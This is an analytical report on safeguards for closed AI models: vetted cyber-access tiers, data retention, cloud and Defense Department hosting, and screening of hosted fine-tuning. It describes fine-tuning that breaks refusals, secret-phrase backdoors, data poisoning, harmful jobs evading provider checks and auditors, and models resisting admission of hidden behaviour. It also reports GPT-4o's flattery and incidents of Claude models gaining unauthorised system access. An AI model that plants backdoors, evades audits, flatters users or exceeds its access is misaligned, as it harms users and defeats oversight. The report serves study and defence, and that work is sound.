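The reversal shows that a developer who controls serving can easily undo a bad release, but it is weaker evidence that the developer will notice one. The faulty model was in general use for about three days, and the problem came to light largely because users complained. Flattery is also easy to notice. If an update had instead made the model slightly worse at advising people about their medicines, few users would have known to complain. A rollback also wouldn't help anyone who had already acted on the bad advice.

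### Access for vetted users only

A developer that checks accounts can also give different people different versions of a model. This has become the main way to release models with strong hacking skills, because people who repair software need much the same help as people who attack it.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected even though automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times.

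Project Glasswing gave the model to large technology companies, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. It expected others to have similar abilities before long and wanted to give defenders a head start. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports some support for that expectation. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10.

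Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. This is good evidence that defenders can still do a lot when access is restricted, but it doesn't show that the vetting kept attackers out, because that would require knowing what they tried.

OpenAI offered access more widely. It had started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it added higher tiers, the highest of which gives access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's much shorter list. A short list is easier to police, but it leaves out volunteers who maintain small programs that thousands of companies depend on.

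The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic opened a three-tier programme on October 6, 2026, and is moving the Glasswing members into the highest tier. Individuals can join the lowest. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has had two tiers since August.

| Tier | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, response to attacks, checking reported flaws |
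| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and the writing of exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some general models, but not on the strongest |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the strongest general models too, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

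Applicants have to give up some privacy and convenience. Anthropic requires individual applicants to show a government photo ID and may also require a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm (one that clients pay to break into their systems) must prove its credentials and attest to background checks on its staff. Anthropic and the US government review every application for the highest tier together. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key.

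Some safeguards remain after approval. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data at every tier, and it keeps its biology filters on. It can also narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Both companies restrict passing the access on, because one vetted account could otherwise serve many people who had not been vetted. A security firm needs separate permission before it uses Anthropic's programme for clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve any product that lets the client write prompts.

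Some applicants will fail for reasons beyond their control. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists as factors an organisation's legal environment, the risk that someone could force it to share access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

As of December 2026, the strongest models in these programmes are Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the model turned 948 Linux flaws into working exploits, compared with 166 for an earlier model.

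OpenAI rates the model's hacking abilities Critical under its own Preparedness Framework. In its 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI said it would not train a system whose risk it rated Critical unless safeguards could bring that risk down to Medium. The company has since revised the framework, so the two ratings may not mean quite the same thing. Still, a customer or government that relied on the earlier statement had no way to hold OpenAI to it. A developer that controls access to its model can quickly tighten or loosen its rules.

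Mythos also shows how much can depend on serving-level safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and only the protections Anthropic runs around it separate the public version from the restricted one. Anyone who stole the public model's weights would therefore have the restricted model too.

### Customers who do not want their data kept

Many banks, hospitals and law firms cannot let a supplier store what they type. Developers have long offered these customers zero data retention, under which the developer discards prompts and answers after processing each request. The filters still work, but the developer cannot review the prompts and answers later.

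Developers became less willing to exempt customers from data retention as their models grew stronger. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required all business customers to accept 30 days of storage for these models, even those with earlier zero-retention agreements. Customers objected, and within three months Anthropic had softened the rule. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company still keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default for every Fable and Mythos model, so CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. Eligible customers can temporarily have zero retention with the Fable models for their own internal use. Older Claude models remain under whatever terms the customer already had.

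Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases as the permanent replacement. The logs stay in the customer's own cloud account, and the customer can encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and alert the customer, whose staff investigate.

As written, OpenAI's current rules are more favourable to customers who want privacy, because those with approval can exclude their content from the 30-day logs. But *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI's existing checks for these customers examine each interaction on its own. Private Safety Processing is meant to address this by using automated systems to look for patterns across related interactions without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of a problem.

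OpenAI reserves the right, with written notice, to deny a customer zero retention for a particular model. It may then keep the exchanges that its filters flag and have people read them, if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Whatever the customer's settings, it keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that people can review them.

These designs should work well against an outsider who has stolen a company's credentials, because the company has a strong reason to act on the alert. They look weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model. Anthropic would be alerting that same customer, although its real-time filters would still apply. OpenAI receives a signal it can act on, but without the text it may struggle to tell a real attack from an authorised test. It expects honest customers to share the relevant material when they appeal. Both systems are too new for anyone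 to have published results.

### Abilities that leave in the answers

A developer that keeps its model's weights private still sends the model's answers to users, who can train another model on them. In this method, known as distillation, a user sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers and fine-tunes their own model on the pairs.

Training one model to copy another by using its output is known to work. The answers in the Alpaca dataset came from an OpenAI model, and DeepSeek made the small versions of R1 by training other companies' open-weight models on R1's output. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but the procedure is the same without the owner's consent. US developers have accused Chinese competitors of using it to copy US models.

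A copy made this way is usually weaker than the original and lacks its filters. It also may not learn to refuse requests, since a copier who asks only ordinary questions collects no examples of refusals. Developers respond with rate limits, bans and contract terms that forbid the practice. Some show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, which leaves a copier less to learn from. But a copier who spreads the work over many accounts can look much like many ordinary customers, so these measures probably do more to slow copying and make it more expensive than to prevent it.

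### Taking the developer's word, and its updates

Outsiders can test a closed model's filters by trying to get past them, but they may lose their accounts for it. They cannot inspect the filters, read the logs or count the false alarms. Most of the figures above come from the companies that sell the models. Outsiders do run some tests, such as the UK institute's simulated attack, but that one measured how capable the models were, which does not show how well their filters work.

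The developers have responded by publishing more and inviting in selected reviewers. Both companies publish system cards, which report a model's test results, with new releases. After three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic said it planned to work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review. Such a review is better than a company's own account, but the company still decides what the reviewer can see.

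Customers also have little say over when a model changes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without asking users whether they wanted the new version. Businesses that use the API have somewhat more control, because OpenAI offers dated versions of many models and a customer can stay with one it has tested until OpenAI withdraws it. For example, OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, and customers using it must switch to another model by then. A developer can also change the filters around a dated version, and may have good reason to if someone has just found a way past them.

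Sometimes the developer has no choice about a model's availability either. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time because of US export controls, and Anthropic restored access for some US organisations after the government approved.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised users a choice of default personalities and more chances to test models before release. Anthropic designed its new retention system with more than 100 business customers, including the largest US banks. Customers that large can evidently get a rule changed. The user who complained in the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* wanted only to know how the model differed from one day to the next.

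## Closed models run by a cloud company or a government

When a developer sells a closed model through a cloud company, the cloud company runs the model instead of the developer, and the public still cannot download the weights. The cloud company also takes over many of the jobs the developer does on its own API, such as checking accounts and keeping logs. The developer still trains the model and decides whether to supply a new version. Most other things depend on the two companies' terms, which changed quickly in 2026.

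### Who does what on the large clouds

When a developer delivers a model to Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud company AWS, AWS copies the software into accounts that its Bedrock team operates. AWS says developers cannot enter these accounts or access the model running in them, so they cannot see the service's logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers.

AWS therefore has to look for misuse itself, and how much traffic it keeps depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company keeps traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days, but only if a classifier flags it. For Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. AWS can ask customers to explain suspicious use, and it can suspend those who break the rules or do not reply.

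The narrower rule probably misses some misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same prompt hundreds of times, hoping one version will get through. If AWS keeps only flagged traffic, its records will contain only the versions the classifier caught. Someone who splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces may leave no record.

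The rules for Fable 5 show how quickly such terms can change. In April 2026, before the model's launch, an earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described fully automated checks with no human review. At most, a developer might receive anonymised figures from the classifiers. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when the model launched in June, customers who wanted it had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which could have people review them. By the autumn, AWS was doing the reviewing itself and no longer sent the text to Anthropic.

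Anthropic kept some influence in that last change. AWS's *Data retention* explains that some developers require human review by AWS as a condition of access to their models, and that Anthropic manages which Claude customers may have zero retention. Anthropic can therefore decide who gets an exemption, even though it cannot read anyone's traffic.

Google Cloud customers must also turn on retention before they can use Anthropic's strongest models, and the retained text stays in Google's cloud. On Microsoft Foundry, customers set retention separately for each subscription. Anthropic applies its usage policy and real-time filters to these models on all three clouds, even for customers with a temporary exemption from retention. On AWS, who handles the retained data depends on the product, because customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data itself.

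Microsoft's terms for other developers' models depend on how the customer deploys them. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers Foundry's older "classic" portal, describes two options. Microsoft can host the model and charge by the token, or the weights can go onto dedicated virtual machines that the customer manages. With the hosted option, Microsoft's content filter screens prompts and answers in real time only if filtering is enabled, so a developer cannot assume that this screening happens.

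### What disappears from the developer's view

Microsoft does not share prompts or outputs with the developers of the models it hosts in this way, but it may share customers' contact details and how much they use the models.

Suppose a marketing firm's usage triples in a week. The developer might learn this and would know whom to call, but it could not tell whether the firm had won a large client or a thief was using its account to write scam emails. Only the firm could find out, or Microsoft if it had kept enough information.

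The developer also can no longer connect events on different services. An attacker could split a job between Bedrock, Foundry and the developer's own API, and each company would see only the part run on its own service. The developer also can't train better filters on misuse that happens on the cloud unless someone sends it examples.

Ordinary faults also become harder to find. OpenAI learned about GPT-4o's flattery largely because ChatGPT users complained. When a bank's app uses a model running on a cloud company's computers, customers complain to the bank. The bank may blame its own software, and the complaint may never reach the people who could retrain the model.

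Many customers want this separation for good reasons. A hospital, for example, has to trust fewer outsiders with its records if the developer never receives them. The host may investigate misuse well, but it earns money from the customers it polices and knows less than the developer about how the model was trained. The developer's test results for the model alone still apply if the host runs the same weights, but results that depended on the developer's filters apply only if the host runs those filters too.

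### Claude in the Defense Department's systems

Government agencies often need looser filters than the public gets, because police analysts read threats and health workers read notes about people in crisis. AWS acknowledges that safety mechanisms cannot distinguish such work from malicious use. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes an example from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency.

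Anthropic makes a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, for national security work. The US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, has used it since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic also cannot read the department's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery.

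| | Fable 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | Models that Microsoft hosts on Foundry (classic) | Claude Gov at the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer sees | No prompts or answers | Customer contacts and usage volume, but no prompts or answers | No prompts or risk scores |
| Filters on live traffic | Always on | On if enabled | None that can block; a monitor only scores prompts |
| Who can read flagged text | AWS staff | Not covered in Microsoft's data terms | Not Anthropic |

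Anthropic updates Claude Gov by training a new model to replace it completely. Cloud providers and the department then test the new model before anyone uses it operationally. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. If a fault like GPT-4o's flattery appeared in Claude Gov, Anthropic could not restore the previous version. The department would have to do that itself or approve a replacement.

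Anthropic's contract terms prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means to enforce either ban and could not directly see whether the department complied. The boundaries are also hard to draw. Scientific American points out that Claude could be finding patterns in intelligence and flagging persons of interest without anyone at Anthropic being able to say where analysis ends and targeting begins.

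### The dispute over permitted uses

In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. It believed Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts.

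On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he also stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in early March the department formally applied the label.

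The department mainly argues that a supplier should not have a say in military operations. MeriTalk quotes acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also said that the company had wanted the department to call it in real time for permission to go beyond one of the bans, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation.

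Anthropic replied that it had no way to interfere with a deployed model. It had stated its restrictions openly, and the department could test every new version. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use the executive had asked about, and he had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

In a court declaration on March 17, Michael made the claim about interference during an operation, but he left it out of his next declaration a week later. The government's lawyers then argued that the danger was in updates, because Anthropic could "poison" a future version of the model.

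Two courts reached different conclusions, partly because they applied different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She read the law in her case as aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, not at open disagreement about a contract. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal decision saying they were "very close" to a deal.

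On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, to the point that Anthropic has no "kill switch", the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions for ever. The majority did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's honest enforcement of its own restrictions.

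The appeals ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

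Both sides are partly right on the technical question. Anthropic could not change the running model, but it did control what went into the next one. Testing reduces the risk of sabotage but doesn't remove it. A hostile supplier could train a model to misbehave only when it receives a secret phrase, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and testers might never type that phrase. But any company that supplies a closed model poses this risk, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than its rivals. The case for singling out Anthropic therefore depended on whether the department could trust the company, and the evidence that it planned sabotage was very weak.

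The dispute also shows that a contractual ban is weak when the developer cannot see what the customer does. Anthropic's executive asked one question about an operation, and the department later used it as evidence against the company, so other suppliers may hesitate to ask such questions.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called the agreement's "safety layer" "safety theater". He runs a competitor and wrote during the quarrel, so his description is weak evidence about the agreement. How much control a safety layer gives OpenAI depends on who runs it. OpenAI keeps some of the control it has over its public API if its own cleared staff run a filter and can update it, but it has little more than Anthropic had if the department runs the filter and can switch it off. Hegseth had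 told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, which suggests that he would resist any filter he could not overrule.

### Running weights that the customer cannot read

A developer may worry more about theft of a model's weights from a poorly guarded host than about how a customer uses the model. Encrypted hardware, often called confidential computing, is meant to let customers run the weights on their own machines without being able to read them.

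The developer delivers the weights encrypted. The customer's processor contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When the machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with that key. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it approved. If they match, the developer sends a decryption key for the weights that only the protected part of that machine can open. The processor then decrypts the weights in a region of memory that other programs and the customer's own administrators cannot read. Any change to the approved software changes the fingerprint, so the developer can withhold the decryption key.

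This protects the secrecy of the weights. It also makes tampering (changing the weights or internal workings in ways that weaken a model's safeguards) harder, because the customer cannot access the weights to retrain them. The protection depends on the chip maker having made no serious mistakes. Researchers have broken such systems before, particularly when they had physical access to the machine, which a customer that owns the machine has.

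Encrypting the weights does not control how the model is used, because the hardware decrypts them for harmful and harmless requests alike. The developer can build a filter into the approved software that the customer cannot remove without losing access to the model, which is a much stronger safeguard than a promise in a contract. But on a disconnected network, the developer cannot see prompts or tell whether people are getting past the filter, which will gradually fall behind new attacks. Encryption also does not prevent distillation.

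A developer could go further and issue keys that expire every month, then stop the model by declining to renew them. This would give the developer the kill switch that the Defense Department feared. An army is unlikely to accept that arrangement, though a bank might.

The customer-held keys in Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards serve a different purpose. They protect the customer's text and do nothing to hide the weights.

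### What the contract should settle

The parties should agree which traffic the host logs, for how long, and who may read it. If the developer isn't allowed to see any text, it can still ask for counts of flagged requests by type and severity. AWS's April terms allowed for anonymised figures of this kind. A developer could at least use them to see whether attempts to misuse its model were rising.

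The contract should name the person who can loosen the filters and require a record of each change. An agency that studies disease outbreaks may need a biology filter relaxed for one team but not for the whole agency. Whoever approves the change should repeat the safety tests with the new setting, since the developer tested the model with the old one.

Incident reports are easy to overlook because each party may believe it has covered its own side. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* makes AWS responsible for incidents in the service and the customer responsible for those on its own side. If the model recommends a dangerous dose to a nurse, the hospital may correct its app without telling the developer, whose other customers are running the same model. A contract can require the hospital to report the incident to the developer within a set number of days, with patients' details removed.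 It can also let the developer ask about a use without putting the agreement at risk.

The customer will want time to test a new version and a guaranteed period in which the old one stays available. The developer will want a shorter deadline for switching when it has found a serious flaw. Somebody also has to pay to keep both versions running.

The right to suspend should match what each party can do. AWS can cut off a customer on Bedrock, so a developer that sells there needs to know what evidence AWS would act on and how quickly. On a classified network, only the customer can stop the model. The developer can only refuse to supply the next version, and the contract should state when the developer may refuse and how long the customer may keep using its current copy.

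## Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

With hosted fine-tuning, customers retrain a model that stays on the provider's computers. Thinking Machines develops models and runs a fine-tuning service. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* places hosted fine-tuning between ordinary API access and public weights. Customers can do more harm by retraining a model than by only prompting it, but the provider can monitor them and revoke their access.

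The provider cannot rely on its original test results, because fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. It has to check the data before training, the model afterwards, or both.

### One job from upload to withdrawal

If the bank from the earlier example sends its 5,000 chat transcripts to such a service, the host first decides whether the bank may fine-tune at all. Microsoft made one form of fine-tuning for GPT-5 generally available in May 2026, but customers need approval to use it. By contrast, Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) take effect as soon as a customer clicks to accept them or starts using the service. A host that vets customers learns who they are, but not what their data will teach the model.

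The host then screens the data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, describes an automatic search for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content. If the system finds any above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused the failure. OpenAI also screens training files. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer posted an error message that listed "too many examples" violating OpenAI's usage policies as a possible reason for rejection, so one bad example may not block a file. The bank's file could fail for an innocent reason, such as containing threats that angry customers made to staff.

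If the file passes, training starts. OpenAI accepts as few as ten examples, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues needed only ten to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023. In a job logged in the forum thread *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, OpenAI's service validated the file in about a second and finished training about 45 minutes later. It created the new model before the safety test began, so the test determines only whether the customer may use it.

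OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories for that test, including hate, violence, propaganda, sexual content, instructions for illegal acts and the handling of sensitive data. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and names the category. The customer can then change the training data and try again. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the finished model and measures how often it produces harmful content, using the same four categories as for the data. Customers cannot change the thresholds. Neither company's guide gives the threshold values.

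None of these 13 categories covers honesty or the security of the code a model writes, so an assistant that misled people about their loans could pass them all. OpenAI advises customers to also run their own evaluations.

Once the model passes, the host can serve it behind the same kinds of filters and logs as any other model. Customers have exclusive use of fine-tuned models that Microsoft hosts and charges for by the token, and can delete them at any time but cannot download them. If misuse is discovered, the host can stop serving the model, and the customer will have no copy. Finding out what went wrong may be harder, because Microsoft's safety evaluation records only whether a model is deployable, so the host could not tell from that record whether the bank's model passed easily or barely.

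### Training on scores

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a scoring rule, called a grader, along with a set of prompts. As OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains, the service has the model produce several answers to each prompt, runs the grader on them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In symbols, it looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise

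$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer and $r$ is the customer's grader. In ordinary fine-tuning the customer's file contains $y$. Here the model writes it during training.

OpenAI's example is a model that answers questions about a company's security, such as whether the company has a dedicated security team. Half the score depends on whether the model correctly chose "yes", "no" or "needs review". A second AI model awards the other half by comparing the first model's explanation with the company's written policy.

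OpenAI screens the prompt file when the job starts, but the file need not include full answers, so there is less to screen. The prompts can be harmless even when the grader rewards something bad. Suppose the bank's grader gave the highest scores to answers that persuaded people to apply for a loan. The model might learn to exaggerate their chances of approval, even though nobody had uploaded a misleading sentence. Wang and colleagues found a more serious effect when they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers and it became broadly misaligned.

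A host can read the grader and could also screen the answers that the model produces during training, since all of this happens on its own computers. OpenAI warns that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve through reinforcement, because there is no good answer to reinforce. Reinforcement should likewise be unable to teach bad behaviour that a model never shows, but it can make rare bad behaviour common.

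### What a random test can miss

Suppose the bank's model gives a dangerous answer to 1 prompt in 10,000. If the host tests it on $n$ prompts drawn at random from the kind people will actually send, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^n$$

A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 9.5% chance of finding a dangerous answer, so it will probably find none. The host would need about 30,000 prompts to raise that chance to 95%. If the bank's customers ask 200,000 questions a month, about 20 of the answers will be dangerous.

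Even if a test finds the fault, the host may not block the model. A host that blocks models only above a certain failure rate would probably allow this one, which gives just one bad answer in 30,000.

The calculation also holds only if the test prompts resemble real use. The poisoned fish recipes that Dubiński and colleagues used in training caused bad behaviour mainly when a conversation turned to fishing, which a general safety test might not cover. If bad behaviour depends on a secret phrase, adding more ordinary prompts hardly helps. Researchers have got harmful training jobs past commercial providers' screening and safety tests.

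A developer that hosts fine-tuning has an advantage over an outsider who tests the same model, because it holds the training data, which may suggest what to test for.

### AI models as auditors

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) used an AI model to exploit that advantage. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model as it was before and after fine-tuning, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt the benchmark to a pattern it found in the data. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

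The team tried it on eight malicious jobs and five harmless ones, with 20 separate audits of each. The malicious jobs were hard to catch because they had all passed OpenAI's existing checks. The share of malicious audits that the auditor caught depended heavily on its tools and on how many false alarms the team allowed:

| What the auditor could do | Caught at 0% false alarms | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% |
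|---|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run the standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data, question both models and adapt the benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Use every tool, including data summaries and its own code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the data was the auditor's most useful single ability. Questioning the models was nearly useless by itself, because the auditor did not know what to ask.

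The detection rate was 56.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but the 1% is uncertain because it rests on 100 audits of only five harmless models, so one unlucky audit makes a large difference. That probably explains why the auditor with every tool caught only 6.2% when the team allowed no false alarms. A single auditor with two tools, reading the data and questioning the models, caught 5.6% with no false alarms. A second auditor with the same two tools caught 49.4%, also with no false alarms, when it reviewed ten earlier audits before deciding.

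If malicious jobs are rare, most alarms would be false, as with the filters on a developer's API. With 1 malicious job in 1,000, roughly one alarm in 19 would be for a malicious job. A host could reasonably send flagged jobs to a person for review, but automatically blocking them all would stop many of its customers' legitimate jobs.

Some of the false alarms reflected a real but unintended loss of safety. For example, one harmless fine-tuning job taught a model Kashmiri, and the resulting model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. Whether to block such a model is a policy question that a better auditor cannot settle.

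*AuditBench* (2026) tested auditors on models that had learned to behave badly and to resist admitting it. Auditors did best with tools that helped them converse with the model without examining its internals. Some tools produced accurate guesses about the hidden behaviour, but the auditors did not always use those guesses well.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave an AI reviewer a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a small model's weights, and a statement of the change's purpose. The malicious versions wrote code that sent its web requests to the wrong address whenever the prompt contained a secret phrase. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 malicious models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged 46 of the 47 malicious models when given a page comparing the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning on six ordinary tasks. For models changed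 only through LoRA's small add-on matrices, the reviewer caught none of 48 malicious cases using the weight summary and 41 using the output comparison.

These results are for a model with 270 million parameters and mostly for one kind of sabotage. When the malicious version changed one character of the address, the reviewer working from the weights missed all 12 cases. Bulut also could not show that the reviewer was better than a simple script reading the same page.

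Hosts could borrow the idea of the brief. When the brief said that the change of address was intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47. With hosted fine-tuning, the customer would write the brief and could lie in it, but a customer who wanted harmful behaviour would have to declare it or leave it out. The auditor could then compare the finished model with the stated purpose.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods of this kind on a model with 4 billion parameters. The strongest method turned the change in weights into ranked lists of words, and in 11 of 12 settings a word naming the hidden behaviour appeared in the top ten. An auditor would still have to recognise which word mattered. Comparisons with harmless models trained on the same prompts showed that two apparent detections were false.

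No single method worked against every type of evasion. One type defeated comparisons of outputs and internal activity but left the comparison of weights mostly unaffected, and another did the reverse. Both, as the team built them, required control over the training procedure or the weights. A customer who can only upload examples controls neither, so hosted fine-tuning is easier to police than a finished model from an unknown source.

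A host can also strengthen the model's safeguards before any customer trains it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) argues for this because a host that discovers a loss of safety afterwards may not know which examples caused it, or whether the customer will train the same model again. Its proposed method needs no access to customers' data and does not change their side of the process. Enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard in the weights, so the method can supplement later checks but not replace them.

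### Harmless jobs that fail

Honest customers lose time when screening rejects their data. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had run the rejected dataset through OpenAI's public moderation tool at a very strict setting, and it flagged nothing. The same file had worked with GPT-3.5. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 complained that OpenAI had rejected a job for harassment, although the data taught a specialised computer language and contained no negative words. According to OpenAI's support system, he was not charged for the failed job. Microsoft likewise does not charge for jobs that fail its checks.

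Some projects need harmful examples as training data. Ayala (2025) describes in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* how she needed violent text to train a classifier, and Microsoft's check rejected 70 items for violence. Her organisation already had permission to change the content filters on a deployed model, but that permission did not cover training. A host could solve this with a separate approval for such projects, though it would have to vet more people.

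The rules can also change between jobs. A customer in the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* repeated an earlier job with the same data and settings, but the new model failed the safety test that the earlier one had passed. The reply was that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this and that rejected jobs might need another day or two. In October 2025, customers in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* found that the safety test itself was crashing. It crashed again in 2026, when the customer whose log appears above lost three finished jobs to internal errors.

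Forum complaints cannot show how common any of this is, because people whose jobs succeed rarely post about it. Some of the complainants may also have misjudged their own data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) provides better evidence of inconsistency, from controlled jobs that researchers ran on OpenAI's service. OpenAI blocked models trained entirely on a collection of ordinary books but allowed a job in which 0.5% of the examples were biased news. The researchers suspected that OpenAI avoided a stricter threshold for training data because a stricter one would have rejected many more harmless files. OpenAI has probably changed its tests in the two years since.

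### Who still offers the service

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI, on May 7, 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there. On July 2 it excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can create new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027.

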